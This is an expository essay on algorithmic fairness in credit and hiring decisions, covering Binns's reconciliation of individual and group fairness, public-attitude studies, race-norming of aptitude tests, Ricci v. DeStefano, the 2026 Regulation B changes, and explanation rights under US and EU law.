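Binns argues that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups rest on the same principles. Individual fairness seems to express consistency, the idea that like cases should be treated alike. Group fairness seems to express egalitarianism, which in one common version holds that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. But applying consistency requires first deciding which cases are alike, and an egalitarian can do that by discounting unchosen disadvantages.

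Suppose a college decides that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could respond with a group criterion, such as equal admission rates, or with individual fairness, treating a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. In both cases, an applicant from the better-off group with a 1550 might lose a place to someone with a 1500.

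If the college instead thinks the difference in scores comes from applicants' own choices, it can compare their raw scores. It can also choose a group criterion that allows the difference, such as equal calibration, which requires a predicted chance of success to be equally reliable in both groups. The applicant with 1550 would then normally rank higher.

| Why the groups differ | Matching form of individual fairness | Matching form of group fairness |
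|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust features for group membership, then compare | Demographic parity |

The measures within each row lead to similar decisions, so Binns sees the conflict as one between the rows. He concludes that an applicant who loses to someone with a lower raw score "cannot complain" unless the applicant denies that structural bias explains the gap. The applicant also cannot demand the baseline on the grounds that it would judge him as an individual, because it too scores him by what happened to earlier people with similar features.

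A public opinion study, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this diagnosis. It surveyed 1,193 Americans about algorithms for hiring or bail. Participants of all political views liked an algorithm that treated similar people alike regardless of group, and disliked one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the algorithm that treated similar people alike, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, white participants rated it lower than other participants did.

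People also disagreed about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, and white participants in the bail study were less likely to. Binns describes this kind of factual disagreement, but the study doesn't show that it caused the different ratings. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination before judging the algorithm, but this had no significant effect on their ratings, which suggests that such disagreements are hard to settle.

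### A biased record and a real difference

In Binns's lending example, women have worse repayment records partly because the clerks are lenient towards men and partly because women are more often single parents, whose expenses are less predictable. Binns would have the bank correct for both, but Andrew's complaint is much stronger against the second correction.

Andrew thinks the better-qualified applicant should get the loan. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes the scores more accurate, so his standard supports the correction. He can still dispute the evidence or the size of the adjustment, but these are disagreements about facts, as Binns's account predicts.

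Now suppose that Bella really does have a 60 percent chance of repaying, because an unfair division of childcare has left her with unpredictable costs. Andrew can accept this explanation and still object that he is the safer borrower and that, since both scores are accurate, giving Bella the loan corrects no error. The loan might also leave her worse off, since a default would damage her credit record.

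There is still a case for lending to Bella. Wu and colleagues quote President Lyndon Johnson as saying that it isn't fair to free someone who has spent years in chains, bring him to the starting line of a race and tell him to compete. Hinsch similarly argues that a procedure can give sound reasons for unequal scores and still produce an unjust distribution of benefits and burdens.

But this shows only that somebody owes Bella something, not that Andrew should be the one to lose a loan. Parity takes loans only from the lowest-scoring people in group A whom the baseline approves, and they probably aren't the ones who gained most from the injustice. If claims and debts belong to individuals, the lender needs a reason to take the loan from Andrew in particular, and the fact that his score is close to the threshold isn't such a reason.

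Binns acknowledges that how far a given decision-maker should be responsible for correcting inequality is a further question, and says it may be even more politically fraught than the causes of group differences. Two people who agree about every cause could still disagree about this as a matter of principle, so Binns's reconciliation works when the records are biased but not completely when the groups really differ. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) note that researchers rarely explain the moral assumptions behind a fairness metric. A lender that adopts demographic parity should at least say whether it is correcting its records or compensating for an injustice outside the bank.

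### Losing a loan and never getting one

All of these complaints use the baseline as the starting point, and defenders of group constraints can fairly object to that. The baseline rejects 32 loan applicants in group B whom the fair model would approve. If the lender had used the fair model first and then switched to the baseline, an audit would have listed these 32 people as the losers. An audit that starts from the baseline instead treats their rejections as normal.

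Some philosophers think these people may already have a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. That standard applies equally to a baseline and any replacement. It also limits how much accuracy the advantaged group should have to give up.

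If Andrew and Bella are both new applicants, neither has a loan to lose. The lender may never have used the baseline, and developers may have trained it only for comparison. Andrew can say he would have got a loan under a model the lender didn't choose, but Bella could have said the same if the lender had chosen the baseline. This comparison doesn't favour Andrew, so the case for either model has to rest on the strength of the applicants' claims.

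People don't always judge such cases symmetrically. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 mostly technical participants considered scenarios about cancer detection in two racial groups. In one, separate models were 88 percent accurate for Race A and 78 percent for Race B. Participants rated a joint model that was 88 percent accurate for both groups, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

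When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants on average rated keeping the difference as the fairest option. They clearly preferred it to 83 percent for both, which would lower Race A's accuracy by 5 points and raise Race B's by 5. They also tended to prefer it to 88 percent for both, which would help Race B without hurting Race A, but the evidence for this preference was weaker. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracies as a reference point. The cause of the gap also seemed to matter, since the ratings of the three options no longer differed significantly when the group with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data.

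The wording of a choice may have a similar effect. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about prison sentences, mortgages, medical insurance and hiring. Between 68 and 80 percent, depending on the scenario, preferred a more accurate system that favoured one group to a less accurate one with little or no favouritism. Some said that favouring a group is better than marginalising one, but Bosri and colleagues reply that the consequences are much the same. This is clearest when places are limited, since favouring one applicant means turning another away.

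These percentages don't show that most people would side with Andrew. The survey illustrated bias with a system that favoured brunettes, who have no history of advantage or disadvantage to correct. Its unbiased option also came with "highly incorrect" results, whereas real constraints often reduce accuracy by only a few percentage points. None of the three studies asked people who had lost something because of a fairness constraint.

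When a new system replaces one already in use, losing a benefit can differ from never having received it. Suppose a lender has renewed Andrew's credit line every year, and he has signed a lease because he expected the next renewal. If a new threshold ends the credit line, he loses his credit and can't pay for the lease. The lender encouraged him to rely on renewal, so it owes him notice or time to adjust. It owes him this even if lenient clerks inflated his score, provided he didn't know. But his reliance doesn't entitle him to the old threshold forever, and a new applicant with the same score, who would have succeeded a year earlier, has no such claim.

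The lender could therefore keep its existing agreements for a limited time and apply the new thresholds to new applicants immediately. If its money is limited, keeping those agreements makes people like Bella wait longer, and they may already have lost more than one loan. Jain and colleagues describe how an early refusal can make later refusals more likely. A woman the lender turned down five years ago has had less chance to build the repayment record it now uses to score her.

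## What the law says about changing scores for the sake of parity

Congress has already dealt with a complaint much like Andrew's. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, a federal agency that helps state job offices match people with employers, adjusted aptitude test scores by race so that each group had about the same chance of a referral. Congress outlawed such adjustments in employment in 1991. Lending has separate rules, and the federal government rewrote an important part of them in 2026.

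### One raw score, three percentiles

The test was the General Aptitude Test Battery, which measured cognitive, perceptual and manual skills. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, from 1989, describes the procedure. The job office combined an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score to a percentile among workers of the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or "other"). The office referred people to employers in order of these percentiles.

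In one job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both ranked at the 70th percentile, so they had the same place in the queue. The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* includes a 1991 table, credited to the Labor Department and other sources, that gives the percentiles for applicants with a raw score of 300.

| Type of job | Black | Latino | White |
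|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, cabinetmakers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Helpers in agriculture and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |
| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |

The adjustment didn't always favour minority applicants. Among the helpers, a Latino applicant received an adjusted score one point below that of a white applicant with the same raw score.

Within-group scoring was an attribute-aware adjustment of finished scores. It kept everyone's order within their group and aimed for demographic parity, but only came close because its percentiles came from national samples of workers rather than from the applicants for a particular job. A National Academy of Sciences committee tried the method on workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that accepted half of the non-minority workers. In the median job, the same cut-off accepted 55 percent of the minority workers.

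### What the committee recommended

In 1986 the Justice Department objected that within-group scoring discriminated against white applicants. According to *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, Gottfredson's critical account from 1994, the Employment Service stopped expanding the system as a compromise while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed it.

The committee defended adjustment on the grounds that the test predicted performance only weakly. It estimated the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at 0.3. At that correlation, someone at the 16th percentile on the test can be expected to reach about the 38th percentile at work, so ranking by raw score screens out many people who would do well. In a study of 136 carpenters, a cut-off on the test would have excluded half of the black carpenters who did good work, compared with 15 percent of the white ones.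 This difference violates the equal opportunity criterion. But the same data support the opposite complaint, that the cut-off was unfair to white carpenters, because half of the white carpenters below it did good work, compared with a quarter of the black carpenters below it.

The committee also thought adjustment would make scores only slightly less predictive of performance. If the offices referred the top 20 percent of majority applicants, they would refer 4 percent of minority applicants using raw scores and 20 percent using within-group scores. With within-group scoring, the correlation between scores and performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 under less favourable assumptions.

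It considered a second adjustment that depends on how well the test works. If *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores and *r* is the correlation with performance, the office adds

$$(1 - r^2)\,m$$

to each minority score. Equally good workers then have the same distribution of scores whatever their group, which is the idea behind equalized odds. With a correlation of 0.3, this closes 91 percent of the gap. A perfect test would need no adjustment.

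Gottfredson objected that the benefit would go to the wrong people. The committee wanted to help able workers whom the test underrated, but offices refer people from the top of the list, so the minority applicants who gain are those with fairly high scores. The objection is fair for able workers with very low scores, who would still miss out. But some applicants just below the old cut-off are also able workers whom the test underrated, and they would gain.

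The committee recommended continuing to adjust scores, and asked the Employment Service to study a plan under which nobody would lose a referral. An office would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In the committee's example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. The top four are three white applicants and one black applicant on the raw ranking, and one white applicant and three black applicants on the adjusted ranking. The office would refer all six people who appear on either list.

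But there are still only two jobs, so if the employer picked at random, the chance of getting one would fall from 50 to 33 percent for everyone on the raw list. The committee conceded that majority applicants could complain about this.

The committee also criticised job offices for giving applicants their percentiles without telling them that each group had its own scale, a practice it called "deceptive". It wanted applicants and employers to see which group the percentile was based on, along with the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. For an applicant at the middle of their own group, that chance would have been 50 percent if they were white and 40 percent if they were black.

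### The 1991 ban

In section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned employers from changing the results of hiring and promotion tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers may not adjust people's scores, apply different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on those grounds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, reproduces the original text in *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991). According to Gottfredson, the bill's sponsors gave in to pressure for the ban while trying to show that it wasn't a quota bill.

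These words cover most of the ways to adjust a finished model when each person's group is known. Setting a separate threshold for each group uses different cut-off scores, matching the groups' score distributions adjusts the scores, and flipping decisions at random at a different rate in each group alters the results. The section has no exception for small adjustments or good intentions. It doesn't define "employment related tests", so a court would have to decide whether a model that scores CVs counts as one.

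The same Act also puts pressure on employers to close gaps between groups. Under section 105, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, or harm to one group from a practice that is neutral on its face. To defend the practice, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can be liable if it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

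Under Section 107, a person's remedies depend on whether considering race or sex changed the decision about them. An employer breaks the law if race or sex was one motive for an employment practice, even if it had other motives. But if the employer shows that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages or order it to hire the person. A man could therefore ask for the job if group thresholds had changed his result from yes to no. If the baseline model would have rejected him too, he could get a declaration that the employer broke the law and some of his legal costs, but not the job or damages. An employer that hadn't kept its baseline model would struggle to prove that it would have rejected him anyway.

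### Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court considered the conflict between these duties in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain, according to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw).

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
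| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. Ten people were eligible for immediate promotion to the eight lieutenant vacancies, and all were white. Nine people, seven white and two Hispanic, were eligible for the seven captain vacancies.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the exam results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out. This was levelling down, since people who would probably have been promoted were not, and nobody was promoted in their place. One of those who sued was Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia. He had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

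The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. The city had rejected the results because of the successful candidates' race, which is intentional discrimination unless there is a valid defence. For that defence, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it hadn't acted. The Court considered an honest fear of liability too weak a test, because it would encourage employers to act on race at the first sign of a gap. It also rejected the firefighters' suggestion that the employer must actually be in violation.

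Minority candidates passed at about half the white rate, but that gap alone didn't meet the legal standard. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact, and the Court found no strong evidence of either.

Two of the city's proposed alternatives resemble changes to a model. The first was to change the exam weights from 60 percent written and 40 percent oral to 30 percent written and 70 percent oral, which would have let the city consider two black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The Court saw no evidence that the new weights were equally valid, and said that switching to them could well have broken the ban on altering scores. The second was banding, which rounds scores to the nearest whole number and treats candidates with the same number as tied. It would have made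 four black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have been illegal. Both changes would have applied the same formula to every candidate, so a rule can break the ban without mentioning race.

### Before and after the results are known

In *Ricci*, the Court left employers free to consider fairness between groups while they design a test. After an employer has set the criteria and given the test, candidates can legitimately expect not to be judged by race. Applying this to predictive models requires some inference, because the case concerned conventional exams.

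| What an employer does | Probable position in US hiring |
|---|---|
| Sets a different threshold for each race or sex, at any time | Section 106 forbids it, if the model counts as a test |
| Scores its current applicants, sees a racial gap, then retrains the model and rescores the same people to close it | Close to what New Haven did |
| Trains an attribute-blind model under a fairness constraint before anyone applies | Closest to the design work that the Court allowed |

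The legal distinction doesn't exactly match the one between post-processing and training. Group thresholds are still different cut-offs even if the employer sets them a year in advance, and retraining can still change known results. Suppose an employer scores applicants in March, dislikes the gap between groups and retrains the model. If it uses the new model only for its June vacancies, the June applicants have no earlier results to change. If it rescores the March applicants, some of them lose places that the first model had given them.

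The third row of the table also carries some legal risk. A blind model reaches parity by giving weight to proxies. If developers give weight to a feature because it helps to identify women, a court might decide that they are treating people differently because of sex. The Court's remarks on banding support that view. But the company that wrote New Haven's exams had oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs, so that the exams wouldn't unintentionally favour white candidates, and the Court counted this in the exams' favour. Oversampling a group in training data has a similar purpose, and *Ricci* gives it some support as long as it happens before anyone applies.

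People who lose out from a score change can bring a claim whichever group they belong to. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group can sue for employment discrimination without meeting a higher standard of proof than members of a minority group.

### Disparate-impact rules in late 2026

Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal an Act of Congress, so section 105 still applies to employers, and workers can still sue under it.

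The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the old version, a lender could be liable for using a neutral criterion that hurt one group more than others, unless the criterion met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't meet as well. The bureau removed this "effects test" on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which the Act allows for disadvantaged groups.

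The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

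The change also weakens a possible defence for lenders that adjust scores. Under *Ricci*, an employer could justify a race-conscious step only by the liability it would otherwise face. If courts accept that the credit Act creates no disparate-impact liability, a lender can't use the Act to justify lowering anyone's score. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court allowed in 2015.

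States can also impose their own disparate-impact liability. In September 2026, a trade group for mortgage lenders sued to block a new rule in New Jersey. The group argues that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is persuasive if lenders can comply only by setting separate thresholds, but less so if they can comply by choosing a different attribute-blind model, which would treat applicants with identical files alike.

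### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders have looked for such models by training many versions and comparing their accuracy and their approval rates by group. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source debiasing tools to build alternatives to some lenders' credit models. These alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well as the originals. The 2026 rule removes one legal reason to search for such models, but the Fair Housing Act and state laws still provide others.

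Lenders use the term "swap set" for the people whose decisions flip between two models, meaning the newly approved and the newly refused. Suppose the lender in the running example finds an alternative model that also results in 460 loans.

| | Baseline approvals | Newly approved | Newly refused | New approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 25 | 35 | 390 |
| Group B | 60 | 18 | 8 | 70 |

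The ratio of the two approval rates rises from 0.60 to 0.72. Reporting only the ratio would omit the 43 people who lose a loan, including 8 from the group the search was meant to help. Some of these changes would also have happened if the lender had only retrained its baseline.

The lender can test both models on past applicants to check that the alternative is no riskier. If the baseline approved an applicant whom the alternative would refuse, the lender knows whether that person repaid. It can only estimate repayment for applicants whom the alternative would newly approve, because it turned them down. If those estimates overstate the risk, the lender will discard alternatives that would have cost it nothing.

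A lender also has to decide how much accuracy to give up. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court referred to an "equally valid" alternative. A lender that takes this literally would reject a model that is 0.3 points less accurate, even if retraining the baseline with a new seed moves its accuracy by 0.5 points. Allowing for that noise would leave more models to choose from. The results of Dai and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small.

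A search of this kind falls within the design stage that *Ricci* protected, because the lender chooses the model before scoring new applicants. But the lender still chooses the model partly for its effect on racial groups, and a court could hold that against the lender.

### What a refused borrower can learn

People in a swap set don't normally find out that they are in it. An American borrower who is refused gets a refusal notice. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The 2026 changes to the regulation left this duty in place.

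A refusal caused by a fairness adjustment is hard to explain in such a notice. Andrew, for example, is in group A and scores 0.78, when the threshold is 0.79 for group A and 0.59 for group B. If the groups are defined by race or sex, an honest lender would have to state that it refused him because of his group, which would admit a violation of the Act. If the lender cited only his income and credit history, it would leave out the decisive reason, because he was approved under the baseline with the same income and history.

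With a blind model, the lender can give truthful reasons without mentioning the constraint. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant (the commentary's example is the age of a car), but needn't explain how or why it counted against her.

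The commentary allows lenders to pick the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that under the baseline model a woman is 2 points below that average on income and 1 point below on length of employment, but makes up for it on other factors and gets the loan. The fair model gives more weight to length of employment because it differs between the groups. She is now 6 points below the average on that factor and is refused. The lender lists "length of employment" on her notice. She learns what to improve, but not that the lender increased the weight or that the baseline model would have approved her.

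Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, has no general requirement that employers tell rejected job applicants why they were rejected.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

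Human review can undo parity. Suppose the lender in the running example rejects 32 people in group A whom it would otherwise have approved, and reviewers reverse half of those rejections. Group A's approval rate then rises by 2 points and the gap starts to reopen. To close it again, the lender would have to reject other people in group A or approve more in group B.

Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula isn't enough. One way to explain them may be to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

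That kind of explanation would reveal group thresholds. If Andrew asked what would have happened with different data, a complete answer would include that he would have got the loan as a member of group B. With a blind model, the answer would be about a proxy, such as two more years in the same job. Both answers describe how the same model would treat different data, so neither shows the individual change, which comes from applying a different model to the same data.

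Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

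Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. It didn't propose delaying Article 86, but it did propose delaying the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a refused borrower may not be able to rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. Even then, a lender could explain the role of its fair model and the main elements of the decision without mentioning that it had trained a baseline.
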